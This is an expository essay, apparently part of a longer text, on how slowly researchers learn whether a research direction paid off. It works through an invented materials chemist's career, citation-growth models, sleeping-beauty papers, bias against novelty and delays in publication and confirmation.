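# Feedback delay and credit assignment in research careers

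## How a researcher learns from a choice of direction

Scientists commit months or years to a research direction before anyone knows whether it will succeed. Some seem to choose better than others, and a natural explanation is that they have learned from how their earlier choices turned out. To learn this way, a scientist needs to see an outcome without waiting too long and connect it to the decision that led to it. Both are difficult with research directions, because the outcome may come years after the choice and also depends on luck, execution, collaborators and fashion. Psychologists who study expertise and computer scientists who build learning programs have both described this problem, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from their work.

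In an invented but ordinary case, Marta, a materials chemist with a new laboratory and money for two students, must choose in year 0 between two families of solid electrolyte, the layer that carries ions inside a solid-state battery. She picks the sulphides. After four months a pilot sample conducts well, a referee likes the grant proposal, and in year 3 the group publishes its main paper. The paper collects nine citations in its first year, a respectable number that doesn't show whether she chose well. Marta can't judge the choice with any confidence until around year 8. By then two other laboratories have reproduced the material, some forty groups have built on it, and a start-up has tried it in a prototype and dropped it. She has also chosen two more directions, in years 3 and 6, without knowing how the first would turn out.

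If all goes well, Marta completes one learning loop in those eight years, starting from the sulphides. The loop has five steps: she chooses a direction, carries out the work, receives a verdict, works out how far her choice was responsible for it (attribution), and makes a later choice differently as a result. If she leaves science in year 7, or draws no conclusion from the evidence in year 8, the loop is incomplete, however good the chemistry was.

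The verdict is the evidence on whether the direction succeeded. The feedback delay is the time from choosing the direction to receiving the verdict. For Marta it is eight years, because it includes the three years between her choice and her paper. An early signal is evidence that arrives before the verdict and correlates with it, such as the pilot sample, the referee's opinion and the nine first-year citations.

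Attribution is the step with the most theory behind it. Since the early 1960s, computer scientists have worked on credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier decisions deserve praise or blame for an outcome. Tavakoli (2021), in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, distinguishes structural credit assignment from temporal credit assignment, which distributes credit over a sequence of actions. Between year 0 and year 8 Marta chose the sulphides, hired a particular student, switched to a different synthesis and gave a well-attended talk, and any of these might have made the difference. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, a psychological study, uses the example of a dinner. A guest who praises the seasoning tells the cook what to repeat, but a guest who just says the dinner was great does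 not. A citation count is much closer to the general compliment, because it doesn't show the researcher which decision to repeat.

Structural credit assignment means dividing credit among causes that operate at the same time. In Marta's case these include her idea, the student's skill, a collaborator's equipment and a surge of public money for batteries. The money also causes confounding, meaning that something other than the decision she wants to judge affects the outcome. It would have raised the citations of almost any battery paper from those years. Wurm, Ernst and Steinhauser (2024), in *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem*, say the problem is hard because nobody can directly observe which actions lead to which outcomes. They gave volunteers a game in which several actions produced several outcomes, without telling them which produced which,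 and the volunteers' choices still showed clear signs of learning. However, the volunteers could learn over repeated plays, while Marta has only one sulphide project to learn from.

What she hopes to get out of her loops is research taste, skill at judging which problems, directions and experiments are worth pursuing. People who try to measure taste tend to narrow the definition. For Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *A Measure of Research Taste*, it is a researcher's ability to focus on impactful contributions, and they measure it from citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define it as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and they measure a paper's impact by the citations it can be expected to collect, added up year by year without end:

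$$\text{impact}=\mathbb{E}[c_1]+\mathbb{E}[c_2]+\mathbb{E}[c_3]+\cdots$$

Here $c_1$ is the number of citations a paper receives in the first year after publication, $c_2$ the number in the second, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ marks an expected value. Good judgement then means picking, from two papers of the same field and age, the one with the larger sum. Two of Marta's troubles appear in this formula. First, the sum runs over every future year, so nobody ever observes all of it, and in practice Tong and colleagues cut it off after a finite number of years. Second, it adds up *expected* citations, but we can observe only one actual citation history per paper, and that history is partly luck.

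Taste may also be partly personal. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, model it as the way a researcher turns assessments of a proposal (how novel, how general, how deep) into a preference. They collected comparisons of proposals from researchers in quantum algorithms and found that some preferred opposite proposals from the same pair, particularly when each proposal was better on a different criterion. Two scientists could therefore agree on everything that happened to the sulphides by year 8 and still draw different lessons.

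### Short loops and long loops

Research taste covers both small and large decisions, and the larger ones take longer to evaluate. A researcher who designs a single experiment, fixes a piece of code or interprets a plot finds out within hours or days whether the decision was sound. It takes months or years to find out whether a problem, or the strategy for a whole project, was a good choice.

If Marta's group runs two experiments a week, by year 8 she has had feedback on about 800 experimental designs, but only once on her choice to work on the sulphides. She may well become an excellent experimenter long before she becomes a reliable judge of problems, so her skill at the bench is weak evidence that she chooses problems well. That skill does help a little when a direction fails, because a chemist who rarely botches a synthesis can at least rule that out as the cause.

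In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah describes taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. He sees the fundamental obstacle to developing it as the time needed to find out whether an idea was any good. Testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste in a year. Researchers who put effort into brainstorming will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try, so they never test most of them. Olah's exercises, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas, provide far more feedback, but of lower quality. He describes the note as rough, and it is based on one researcher's experience rather than data.

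A few verdicts a year is still far more than Marta gets. Part of the gap probably comes from the field, since many machine-learning experiments need only a computer. The rest comes from what each counts as a verdict. Olah asks whether an idea turns out well when somebody executes it, while Marta, in year 8, asks whether anything came of it.

### What it means for a direction to pay off

A direction can succeed by producing results that are true, that other scientists use, or that are useful outside science. Researchers learn about each kind of success after a different delay. Marta may learn that her material conducts as well as she reported when the first outside laboratory reproduces her result, perhaps in year 4 or 5. Citations accumulate slowly, so it took until year 8 to become clear whether her peers would build on her work. It is still unclear whether the material will ever go into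 a battery that people buy. The start-up's failure counts against it, but another company may succeed with it in year 20.

A result's correctness, its popularity among researchers and its practical use don't always go together. A result can be true and ignored, or popular and wrong, and an engineer can use a material for decades without citing anybody. A scientist who learns only from whether results hold up will get feedback more often than one who waits for practical use, but will learn only which directions yield sound results, not which of those results anyone will want.

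Most attempts to measure taste rely on use by peers. Tong and colleagues defend this choice by appealing to David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They treat a paper's citation count as such a verdict by the scientific community. Specialists in citation data disagree about whether citations can be read this way. *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020), a citation analysis of papers that the American Mathematical Society had picked out for featured reviews, reports that many researchers study citations without believing that they necessarily measure value or impact, while others endorse them as such a measure. The cautious view seems better, because a citation is decent evidence that somebody found a paper worth mentioning, but poor evidence that the paper is right, since critics cite too, and poorer evidence that anyone outside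 science has benefited. Scientists still have reason to pay attention to citations because, as Koltun and Hafner point out, citation metrics can inform hiring, promotion and funding.

### The argument from slow feedback

In these terms, a familiar worry about research careers becomes an argument with five premises:

1. Verdicts on research directions arrive years late.
2. The verdicts are noisy and confounded.
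3. A career therefore holds few informative learning loops.
4. Scientists learn to choose directions mainly from completed loops.
5. AI learners can escape the limit.

Feedback on a research direction comes late almost by the nature of research. Someone has to judge the direction while it is still a proposal, but Fan and colleagues observe that most of the useful signals (outcomes, reviews, follow-up work, citations) emerge only once the research has unfolded. They add that some fields have more of these signals than others. Some computer-science conferences publish structured reviews of submitted papers, while quantum research has few comparable records and weaker public signals. In another field, Marta's delay would be different, and so would the amount of evidence she had at the end of it.

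Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), writing about software that learns from rewards in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that feedback in most decision problems comes late and with little information about its causes, so a learner struggles to tell a lucky outcome from one that good decisions produced. More feedback loops will average out this noise, but Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) warn in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* that larger samples may not help when there is a systematic distortion, such as confounding. They call a learning environment "kind" when feedback is plentiful, accurate and tied to the right action, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing.

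Their example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century physician in New York who was known for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. The physician felt patients' tongues to make the diagnosis, and the predictions always came true because the physician's hands carried the infection from one patient to the next. A celebrated scientist whose enthusiasm draws fifty other groups into a direction could receive equally flattering feedback. Learners can also deprive themselves of feedback through their own choices. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever once went badly and so never discover that they were wrong about it. For example, a chemist who drops polymers after one bad year will not find out how a second year would have gone.

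The premise about careers follows mostly by arithmetic from the two before it. If a researcher waits eight years for the verdict on each choice before making the next, a forty-year career has room for five verdicts. Marta did not wait, so she will get more than five, but she made her choices in years 3 and 6 before she had the verdict on her first. The loops must also be "informative", so a verdict that she cannot trace to any decision should count as less than a whole loop.

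A separate empirical claim is that scientists learn to choose *mainly* from completed loops, and its support comes from the psychology of expertise. Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had the chance to learn its regularities. Chess masters meet both conditions. By one estimate they can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, and strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn that many. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience produces expertise only when it brings immediate and accurate feedback.

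People may not learn from feedback even when they receive it. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and the training school's statistics showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt that he understood each candidate as well as before, so the last step of the learning loop did not happen.

None of these works is about choosing a research direction, and they describe conditions for learning from one's own experience. Scientists also learn from advisers, from papers and from watching colleagues fail, but the premise is that they learn less in these ways than from their own experience.

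The claim about AI rests on two routes. One is retrospective training, in which a model studies thousands of old choices whose outcomes are already known, so it doesn't have to wait for them. The other is for AI systems to do research themselves and pool what they find. Oliver Sourbut's essay *You can't skip exploration* lists the advantages they would have in principle: copies of a system could share observations directly, there could be far more of them than there are human researchers, and together they could observe much more than the longest-lived human expert. If this is right, it matters considerably, because, as *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure research taste in language models, argues, a system that picks the right experiments gains more insight from the same computing power.

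The main reservation also comes from Sourbut's essay. Taste is specific to a domain, comes from experience in it, and can lose its value as the research frontier moves, especially quickly in a field like AI. Even the best reasoner, with everyone's general knowledge combined, would have to run experiments to learn what nobody yet knows. The nearest thing to an exception Sourbut allows is a domain with a perfect simulation, where researchers can run the experiments inside the simulation, which may be faster.

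## How long citations take to show which papers mattered

The argument from slow feedback starts from the claim that researchers learn years late whether a research direction was good. Citations allow the most direct test of this claim because databases record the year of each one, for millions of papers and sometimes over more than a century. However, citations measure only use by other researchers, and they are counted for single papers, while a direction usually produces several. The waiting times below also start at publication, so Marta has to add the three years before her paper to each one.

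Citations take years to accumulate, and analysts disagree, with good evidence on both sides, about how soon an early count can substitute for the final one. Some put it at two or three years. Others think that even ten years of data are a poor guide to which papers end up mattering most.

### How a paper gathers citations

In *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, Wang, Song and Barabási (2013) explained citation histories with three mechanisms. Preferential attachment means that a paper's chance of gaining another citation is proportional to the number it already has, since researchers come across well-cited papers more often. Ageing means that a paper's novelty fades as later work absorbs its ideas. Fitness accounts for differences in how novel and important other researchers perceive papers to be. It represents the community's response to a paper, not the paper's intrinsic value, so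 a famous author's name could raise it, just as a good idea could.

The chance that somebody cites the paper at time $t$ after publication is then proportional to the product of the three:

$$\Pi(t)\propto \eta\, c(t)\, P(t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the fitness, $c(t)$ the number of citations so far and $P(t)$ the ageing curve, for which they use a log-normal function:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma t}\exp\left(-\frac{(\ln t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

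This curve climbs to a peak and then declines with a long tail. Solving for the total number of citations gives

$$c(t)=m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}-1\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. Three numbers describe each paper. The relative fitness $\lambda$ is its fitness compared with other papers, the immediacy $\mu$ governs how soon its citations peak, and the longevity $\sigma$ governs how slowly they die away. The constant $m$ is the average number of references in a new paper. The model's builders set it to 30 and found that their results didn't depend on the choice.

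The exponential comes from preferential attachment, as differentiating the formula shows:

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\lambda\,P(t)\,\big(c(t)+m\big)$$

A paper gains citations in proportion to the number it already has plus $m$, at a rate that changes with the paper's age. Without $m$, a paper with no citations could never get its first. For papers with small $\lambda$, existing citations hardly affect the growth. Wang and colleagues put the threshold at $\lambda=0.25$, or about 8.5 citations over a paper's lifetime.

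If we let time run on for ever, $\Phi$ goes to 1, and the formula gives what they call the ultimate impact:

$$c^{\infty}=m(e^{\lambda}-1)$$

In this model, how quickly a paper catches on doesn't affect how many citations it ends up with, because neither $\mu$ nor $\sigma$ appears in the formula for that total. The model also gives an impact time of about $e^{\mu}$, which is meant to represent how long a paper takes to collect most of its citations.

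For one paper from the *Physical Review* journals, the fit gave $\lambda=2.87$, $\mu=7.38$ and $\sigma=1.2$. A $\mu$ of that size makes sense only if time is in days, so the impact time is $e^{7.38}\approx 1{,}604$ days, or 4.4 years. The ultimate impact is $30\times(e^{2.87}-1)\approx 499$ citations. At five years, or 1,826 days, $(\ln 1826-7.38)/1.2\approx 0.108$ and $\Phi(0.108)\approx 0.543$, so the fitted count is $30\times(e^{2.87\times 0.543}-1)\approx 113$ citations. The table compares this paper with an invented one that has $\lambda=1$, $\mu=5.94$ and $\sigma=1$.

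| Years since publication | Citations, fitted paper | Citations, invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 19 |
| 2 | 33 | 33 |
| 5 | 113 | 47 |
| 10 | 231 | 51 |
| 30 | 422 | 52 |
| Eventually | 499 | 52 |

After one year, the paper that will end up with fewer citations is ahead. After two years the papers are level, although one will finish with nearly ten times as many citations as the other. A paper with nine citations in its first year, like Marta's, could be either kind.

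The example also shows that "the bulk" overstates what arrives by the impact time. The fitted paper has only 96 of its 499 citations after 4.4 years, and it doesn't reach half of them until year 11. In general, the share that has arrived by the impact time is $1/(1+e^{\lambda/2})$, which is always below a half and shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. It is 38% for the invented paper and 19% for the fitted one. So the model implies that, by the impact time, the most successful papers have received the smallest share of their eventual citations.

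Wang and colleagues found something similar in real data. They selected papers with $\lambda$ close to 1 from three journals of very different prestige, *Physical Review B*, *PNAS* and *Cell*. The *Cell* papers gathered citations faster at first, but by year 20 the groups had converged towards the predicted total of 51.5. When the researchers instead selected papers with equal counts at year two, the counts grew further apart every year. Some of the convergence is built in, because $\lambda$ is estimated from the citation history. The divergence doesn't depend on that estimate, and it is the more useful result for anyone considering judging a paper at two years.

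Counting citations over a short window can even make a journal's impact seem to fall when it is rising. A journal's Impact Factor is roughly the average number of citations its papers from the previous two years receive in the current one. According to the model, the ultimate impact of a typical *Cell* paper rose from 366 citations in 1996 to 573 in 2005, but the journal's Impact Factor fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 over the next decade. The typical paper's impact time had lengthened from 2.4 years to 4, so a smaller share of its citations fell inside the two-year window.

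### Forecasts over thirty and fifty years

To test the model's predictions, Wang and colleagues estimated the three parameters for the *Physical Review* papers of the 1960s, using each paper's first five years of citations. They then drew an envelope around each paper's most likely citation path, wide enough to reflect the uncertainty in the estimates. Thirty years after publication, 93.5% of the papers lay inside their envelopes. Three older growth curves (the logistic, Bass and Gompertz models) did far worse, underestimating the citations of more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

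The score of 93.5% is a good result, but it shows only that the model's estimate of its own uncertainty was about right. The comparison with the older curves suggests that the envelope reached about two standard deviations from the forecast. If the errors followed a bell curve, around 95% of papers would fall inside such an envelope however wide it was. The range could therefore still be wide, and a scientist who learns that a paper will end up somewhere between modest and excellent hasn't learned much about the choice behind it.

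Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't account for a "second act", such as the bump in citations to old superconductivity papers after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s, or for long delays like that of Erdős and Rényi's work on random graphs, whose citations rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science emerged. In both cases the cause lay outside the paper's own history, so no amount of early data would have revealed it. They also report that early and long-term citations correlate for most papers, but that the correlation breaks down for the discoveries cited most in the long run.

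Reia and Fontanari (2021) examined that breakdown in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*. They tracked fifty years of citations to 4,669 papers published in the American Physical Society's journals from 1960 to 1968. For each paper they plotted cumulative citations as a share of the fifty-year total, and an algorithm sorted the curves into four classes by shape alone. Papers in the fastest class had collected more than half of their fifty-year citations within two years. In the other classes the share was about 24%, 14% and 7%.

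After two years, the four classes had similar numbers of citations per paper. After fifty years, the slowest class, with 374 papers, had the most per paper, and about 60% of its papers were in the most cited tenth of the whole sample. The link between the slowest shape and the highest counts is striking because the algorithm used no information about totals. The typical curve for this class bends upwards about 20 years after publication, long after most evaluations of the researchers involved.

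Reia and Fontanari then used the citation model of Wang, Song and Barabási to predict papers' citation counts at year fifty from ten years of data. The model worked well for the two faster classes, which made up 71.5% of the sample, although for the fastest class it was more accurate to assume that a paper would never be cited again. For the slowest class, the model missed by about 40% on average. Earlier tests had stopped at thirty years. Extending the test to fifty made no difference for the two faster classes but revealed the model's failure in the slower ones.

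Reia and Fontanari conclude that citation counts are essentially worthless for evaluation, even if one accepts them as a proxy for importance, but their figures support a weaker claim. By year ten, the classes were already in their final order by median citations, so the counts did become informative, though late. An average miss of 40% on a paper that ends with 500 citations is an error of 200, and the paper would usually still look important. The sample also includes only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, about a fifth of what the journals published, so it provides no evidence about papers that began with none.

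That last restriction is common. *SciSciNet* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2023), a public database of more than 134 million publications, provides fitted values of the citation model for papers from many fields, but it too includes them only for papers that received ten or more citations within ten years. A paper with almost no citations provides too little data to fit the model.

### When two or three years are enough

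The case for counting citations over short periods comes from studies of large numbers of ordinary papers. In *Towards a new crown indicator*, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) counted the citations that papers from 1999 had received by the end of each year up to 2008. They then correlated the early counts with the 2008 count, where a correlation of 1 means an exact linear relationship. In biochemistry and molecular biology, the correlation was 0.55 for counts at the end of 1999, 0.79 for 2000 and 0.88 for 2001. In mathematics, it was 0.25, 0.59 and 0.74 for the same years.

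Much of the gap between the fields arises because early citations are scarce in mathematics. By the end of 2000, the average biochemistry paper had 3.4 citations and the average mathematics paper had 0.2. Mathematics didn't reach an average of 3.4 until 2008. When most papers have no citations, a single one from a friendly colleague raises a paper's rank sharply. In mathematics, the correlation between early and final counts passed 0.9 by the end of 2004, five years after publication. All such correlations slightly overstate how well early counts predict later citations, because the final count includes the early one.

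Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2011), in *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy*, reached the most favourable conclusion. They ranked 37,430 Italian publications from 2001 by their citations at the end of each year, and compared each ranking with the one for 2008. By the end of 2003 the rank correlation was 0.965 in astronomy, 0.871 in physical chemistry (the category closest to Marta's work) and 0.793 in applied mathematics. They argue that two years are enough in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, and three in engineering and the earth sciences. They make an exception for mathematics, where more than a third of the papers cited by 2008 had no citations at the end of 2003.

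They also sorted papers into five groups, one for uncited papers and four for the citation quartiles of the rest. The share of chemistry papers that were two or more groups away from their 2008 group fell from 36.7% at the end of 2001, the year of publication, to 6.4% at the end of 2003.

These findings are compatible with the physics papers whose citations at two years didn't show how they would fare over fifty, because the two studies measure different things. Abramo and colleagues stop counting after eight years, which they consider longer than any policymaker would want to wait, so a rise in citations in year 20 can't affect their ranking. The groups are also broad. A paper with ten citations in five years is probably in the top quarter already, and it stays there whether it finishes with 60 citations or 600. Finally, slow, successful papers are rare. The 374 in Reia and Fontanari's slowest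 class were about 1.7% of everything the journals published in those years, so misplacing all of them would hardly change the correlation across all papers.

Jian Wang's *Citation time window choice for research impact evaluation* (2013) followed journal papers from 1980 for 31 years, across all the fields in the Web of Science database and without counting self-citations. Early and total citation counts were less correlated for highly cited papers than for less cited ones, so this problem isn't limited to physics. Fields differed clearly in how fast their papers aged, but the differences within fields were more striking. Many papers in the slowest field aged faster than many in the fastest. Adjusting the counts for field didn't make short citation windows more accurate.

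He nevertheless recommended fairly moderate citation windows. Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018), in *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*, quote him as finding three years sufficient for biomedical research and seven necessary for mathematics and the humanities.

Early citation counts sort ordinary papers quite well but miss many of the exceptional ones, so how long Marta must wait depends on what she wants to learn. By year 5 or 6, two or three years after her paper came out, she could probably tell whether it ranked in the upper or lower half of its field. That is enough to learn which kinds of research direction produce papers that nobody reads. To learn which kinds produce the papers that a field later depends on, she may have to wait until she is close to retirement. This second lesson is more valuable because citations are so concentrated.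 Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021) note in *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* that fewer than 1% of papers receive nearly half of all citations.

### Novel papers start slowly

The delay affects some kinds of research more than others, so the missed papers are not a random selection. If they were, they would matter less, because a researcher could treat early counts as noisy and average over more of them.

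Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, measured the novelty of 661,643 research articles from 2001 by the journals each article cited. A pair of journals counted as new if no earlier article since 1980 had cited both, and it counted for more if few other journals had been cited alongside both. One of their examples is a paper showing that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that regulates genes. It cited 42 journals, and nine of the 861 possible pairs were new, mostly between a journal on gene expression and journals of psychiatry or pharmacology. This put it in the top 1% of its field for novelty.

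About 89% of articles made no new combination. The researchers called an article highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it made at least one new combination but scored lower. They estimated how likely each type was to be among the 1% most cited articles in its field, using citation windows of one to fifteen years. The table uses their regression results to show how each type's odds differed from those of similar articles that made no new combination. The one-year window covers only the calendar year of publication.

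| Citation window | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 27% lower | 24% lower |
| 2 years | 25% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 years | no clear difference | 10% lower |
| 4 years | 15% higher | 7% lower |
| 5 years | 17% higher | no clear difference |
| 9 years | 40% higher | 7% higher |
| 15 years | 57% higher | 13% higher |

Highly novel papers are at a disadvantage in citations for the first two years after publication and pull ahead from the fourth. Moderately novel papers don't pull ahead until the ninth year. Their eventual advantage is much smaller, so it takes longer to show up.

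Highly novel papers were also riskier. Over fifteen years they had 18% higher odds of landing in the top tenth of their field rather than the middle, and 15% higher odds of landing in the bottom tenth. Most of their extra success came from other fields. Their odds of being in the top 1% by citations from those fields were 95% higher, but they had no clear advantage within their home field even after fifteen years. A chemist who judged a novel direction by the response of other chemists might never see evidence that it had succeeded.

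Novel papers were slow to gain citations even in prominent journals, so weaker journals don't fully explain the delay. They do tend to appear in journals with lower Impact Factors, about 17% lower for the highly novel ones. Wang and colleagues counted a new combination only if it reappeared in at least one later article within three years, which excludes novel ideas that nobody followed up. They got consistent results when they relaxed that condition. They didn't find the early disadvantage in the arts and humanities, where the database covers the literature poorly.

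These effects are small for any individual. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, 57% higher odds raise that to about 1.6%, a difference no scientist could notice in her own record. But two-year counts err consistently in one direction. A scientist who used them to compare her projects would tend to conclude that unusual combinations aren't worthwhile, and a hiring committee using the same counts would agree. Collecting more two-year counts would only make her more confident in that conclusion. Hogarth and colleagues warned about this kind of systematic distortion.

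### Sleeping beauties

In the most extreme cases, papers go almost unnoticed for decades and then become popular. Eugene Garfield, the founder of modern citation indexing, wrote about this delayed recognition from the 1970s onwards, and in 2004 Anthony van Raan named such papers sleeping beauties. Early definitions relied on cut-offs, such as at most one citation a year for ten years. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the cut-offs with the beauty coefficient $B$, a score that anyone can compute for any cited paper.

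To compute it, plot the paper's citations per year against its age. Draw a straight line from the first point, $c_0$ citations at age 0, to the highest point, $c_{t_m}$ citations at age $t_m$. In each year up to the peak, measure how far the actual count $c_t$ falls below the line, divide by that count (or by 1 if it is zero), and add up the results:

$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t+c_0-c_t}{\max\{1,c_t\}}$$

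Suppose a paper receives 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 10 citations in its first six years, and never more than 10 in any later year. A straight line from the first year's count to the sixth year's count rises by two citations a year.

| Age in years | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in the year | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Gap divided by citations (or by 1) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

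The last row adds up to $B=13$. If the citations had risen steadily along the line, $B$ would be 0, and a paper whose citations rose quickly and then levelled off would have a negative score. Ke and colleagues also define an awakening time, the age at which the count is furthest from the line, which here is age 4, just before the jump. A very large score requires both a long period with few citations and a high peak. A paper with no citations for fifty years and then 100 in a single year would have a $B$ of 2,450.

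Some real papers reach such values. Ke and colleagues computed the coefficient for 22 million papers in the natural and social sciences. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete scored 2,258, with an awakening in 1994. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting planes to points, an origin of principal component analysis, scored 3,978, with an awakening in 2002. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper on adsorption in solutions, which also had its awakening in 2002. Pearson was an influential statistician and Einstein was already famous, so an author's reputation doesn't guarantee that citations will show a paper's importance early.

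Late recognition often comes from another discipline. For about 80% of the thousand papers that scored highest for delayed recognition, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field. An anthropologist's 1977 study of conflict and fission in a small group drew little notice for about 30 years. Then Girvan and Newman used its data to test methods for finding communities in networks, and the data became a standard benchmark. The anthropologist could not have planned for this, and the late citations reflect the needs of network scientists more than his judgement in 1977.

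Garfield's own 1980 paper on delayed recognition is another case. *Forsaking your own* (2025) reports that it had only 10 citations by 2004, when van Raan published an article on the same idea under a livelier name, "sleeping beauties." Garfield's paper then received 187 more citations, about 75% of them from papers that also cited van Raan. It had waited 24 years for this attention, and much of it came because of the new name.

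Standard citation models don't produce such histories. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations in a physics database while keeping their order in time, the largest coefficient was 30. Reassigning the citations by preferential attachment also gave a much narrower range of coefficients than the real data. Under preferential attachment, a paper with few citations has little chance of gaining more, so something from outside has to break the pattern.

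#### How common they are

Garfield came to think that delayed recognition hardly happens. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004), he and Glänzel analysed 450,000 articles from 1980. They counted a paper's recognition as delayed if it was rarely cited for five years and then highly cited over the next fifteen, with at least 50 citations or ten times its journal's long-run average. Bornmann and colleagues report that 1.3 papers in 10,000 qualified, which would be around 60 papers. Ke and colleagues disagree that delayed recognition is so rare. They find no natural gap between the coefficients of sleeping beauties and those of normal papers, and they conclude that the phenomenon is far from exceptional.

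Later counts haven't settled how common delayed recognition is, because each depends on the threshold the analyst chose. Bornmann and colleagues adjusted citations for field and year, required a late peak well above the field's average, and found 315 delayed papers among 5.37 million, or about 0.6 in 10,000. Miura and colleagues found 36,847 sleeping beauties in the Scopus database, but they defined them as the top 1% by beauty coefficient among the top 5% by citations, which gives 5 in 10,000 for any dataset. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), a study of papers that open up new territory, treats any positive coefficient as a sign of delay. In Ke and colleagues' largest dataset, 65.6% of papers have a positive coefficient. The coefficient has no parameters, but *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that the user still has to choose the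 threshold.

The estimates run from fewer than one paper in 10,000 to about two thirds of all papers, though there is little real disagreement about the data. A continuous spectrum makes any dividing line arbitrary, but extreme cases can still be rare, just as very tall people are rare even though height varies continuously. Van Raan, who also describes a continuous range from mild to extreme in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), found that the chance of awakening from a deep sleep falls rapidly as the sleep gets longer. In the equation he fitted to his earlier data, doubling the length of the sleep cuts the number of papers by a factor of about six and a half. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), which adopts and extends the beauty coefficient, still calls delayed recognition more or less rare.

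The extreme cases are too rare to affect what most scientists learn from their careers. At Glänzel and Garfield's rate, a researcher who wrote 200 papers would have less than a 3% chance of producing even one such case. Milder delays are a bigger problem. In Ke and colleagues' data, a coefficient of about 33 is enough to put a paper in the top 1%, and a paper with no citations for eight years and then ten in one year would score 35. Its author may well have abandoned that line of research by year five.

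Some very influential methods had delays of this milder kind. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) sorts citation histories in statistics into four patterns, and its examples of sleeping beauties include the 1996 paper that introduced the lasso, a method for selecting variables, and the 1995 paper on controlling the false discovery rate. Both drew few citations in their first years. Unlike Pearson, their authors could see the success within their working lives, but an evaluation three years after publication would have missed it.

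How long scientists take to recognize a paper is also a poor predictor of how long inventors take. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) computed two beauty coefficients for each of about 850,000 papers, one from citations in other papers and one from citations in patents, and found a correlation of 0.09 between them.

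## Long projects, late confirmation and the wait for practical use

Citation delays are only part of the time it takes scientists to find out whether their work succeeded. They also need time to do the work, publish it, have others confirm it and see it used in practice, and these delays have different causes. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where investigators register their trials and regulators date their decisions.

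### From the choice to a published paper

A doctorate usually takes three to six years, depending on the country. The main grants of the European Research Council and the US National Institutes of Health last up to five years. A scientist who publishes only at the end of a five-year grant waits about five years before anyone can cite the work.

Much of the delay in publishing a clinical trial can come before the results reach a journal. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research, including one that followed AIDS trials in the United States. The median trial took 2.6 years from registration to completion. The investigators then took a median of 1.4 years to submit the results to a journal, and publication took another 0.8 years. The median time from registration to publication was 5.5 years, which is more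 than the sum of the three stages because medians don't add up exactly.

The people who run a trial can usually see the result soon after it ends, so the delay in publishing mostly affects everyone else. Morris and colleagues cite a review in which trials with positive results took four to five years to be published, while those with negative or null results took six to eight. Scientists who read about a young field therefore see the successes first, and a research direction can look better in its early years than it will once the failures are published.

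### Results that have to wait for an instrument

In 1964 several physicists, including Peter Higgs, François Englert and Robert Brout, proposed a mechanism that could give mass to particles that carry forces. The theory implied the existence of a new particle, now called the Higgs boson. To find it, experimenters had to create it in high-energy collisions, which no existing machine could do. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, first circulated protons in 2008, and physicists there announced the particle's discovery in 2012. In *The Nobel Prize delay*, Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) describe the confirmation as taking about half a century of intense work.

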